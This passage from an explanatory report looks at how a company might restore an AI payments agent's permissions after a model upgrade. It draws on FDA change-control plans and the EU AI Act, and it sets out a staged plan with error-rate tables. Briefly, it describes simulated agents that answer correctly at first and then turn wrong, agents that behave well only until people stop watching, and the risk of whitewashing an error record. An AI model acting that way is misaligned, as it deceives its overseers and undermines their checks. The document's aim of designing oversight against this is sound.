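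All the views can accept that a change of name alone doesn't make an agent more or less reliable. They can also all accept a permanent log, because last month's payments still happened even if the old record stops counting entirely after a version change. They disagree most about a new model with the old memory. Giving the old record a weight between 0 and 1 offers a compromise on the forecast, but it doesn't settle who should hold the payment permission. It also needs a safeguard against whitewashing, because a low weight helps an agent with 40 past errors and hurts one with 4.

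### Rules for changing approved AI systems

Regulators already have to decide when an approval still applies after a software change. Neither of the regimes below is likely to cover an agent that only pays suppliers, but the company could use both as models for its own rules.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without another application. The law behind this, section 515C, covers every type of device, as the FDA said in a webinar. The FDA's current advice for AI software is its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations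 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the guidance is non-binding, but a maker has to carry out an authorised plan exactly as written.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they go on sale. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

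| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, and passes the planned tests | Keeps its authorisation | Keeps its assessment |
| Planned, but fails the planned tests | Needs a new submission | Probably needs a new assessment |
| Unplanned, and affects compliance | Needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment |
| Unplanned new purpose | Needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment |

The second EU entry is an inference from Schnurr's point that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

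In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the old approval still covers the tool depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Under the Act, a new model doesn't always make a new system, as it would under the strict configuration view, but the old approval doesn't cover every model the vendor might choose. A growing memory file might count as planned learning if the provider had described and assessed it in advance, though this too is an inference.

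A new assessment needn't repeat every test. Schnurr cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, which says that makers don't have to redo tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. Quill's owner could likewise keep its old test results for the bank connection and test only how the new model reads invoices. But a planned change can cause trouble in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a separate alarm system performs worse after a routine update to the hospital system whose surgical risk scores it relies on. If other software uses Quill's judgements, the company should test that software too.

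The EU rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the AI Act's own list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The grace period applies by "type and model", where "model" means a product model rather than a trained network. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on when a routine update becomes a substantial modification.

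### Restoring permissions in stages

The company could write a similar plan for Ledger before the upgrade, with the tests Quill must pass and the payment limit that each result would earn. One way to set those limits is to keep the possible loss per invoice constant. From Ledger's 1,000 invoices, the company could be 95% sure that the error rate was no higher than about 0.91%. With a $5,000 limit, it had therefore accepted an expected loss of up to about $46 per invoice, assuming that each error cost the full $5,000. Dividing $46 by Quill's upper limit gives the equivalent payment limit. At λ = 0.1, it rises as follows:

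| Quill's error-free live invoices | 95% upper limit on error rate | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | About $1,250 |
| 50 | 2.4% | About $1,850 |
| 150 | 1.5% | About $3,100 |
| 307 | 0.9% | $5,000 |

The starting figure is close to the $1,000 limit for untested agents, which the company could use instead to be safe. If one of the first 50 invoices contained an error, the limit would be about $1,300 instead of $1,850. The company would restore the permission in four steps:

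1. **Replay.** Quill works through old invoices and planted frauds but can't send money. The company uses the results to set λ, while the old model or a person handles live payments.
2. **Supervised work.** Quill pays invoices below its current limit. For larger ones it records a decision, and a person checks it before paying.
3. **Increases.** The company raises the limit when Quill reaches the next row of the table, and lowers it after an error.
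4. **Random checks.** Once Quill has its $5,000 limit back, a person still checks a small sample of payments.

The second step matters because success on small invoices is weak evidence of success on large ones. It also keeps providing evidence about work that Quill can't yet do alone. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, a strict cut-off on trust nearly stopped the system from detecting liars, but its F1 score was 0.94 when agents instead chose low-rated peers less often. The random checks are for agents that behave well until people stop watching. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers at first and then only wrong ones. Their system caught 95% of these agents during the run, but only after the wrong answers had started.

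If a person spends five minutes on each of the 307 invoices, the checks take more than 25 hours of work, spread over about three weeks at 20 invoices a day. Large payments could take much longer to check. If only four invoices a day exceed $1,250, Quill needs 75 working days to make 300 decisions on them. The checks may delay payments to suppliers, and a reviewer who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may stop reading carefully. The company can test both the reviewer and Quill by adding a few false invoices to the queue.

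Caution is also more of a burden when the model changes often. An owner who switched as often as Meiklejohn would keep returning to the first step, and might do better to keep payments on one stable model and try new ones on replayed invoices. A provider may also withdraw the old model before the replacement is back at the old limit, so the company needs people who can approve the larger payments until then.
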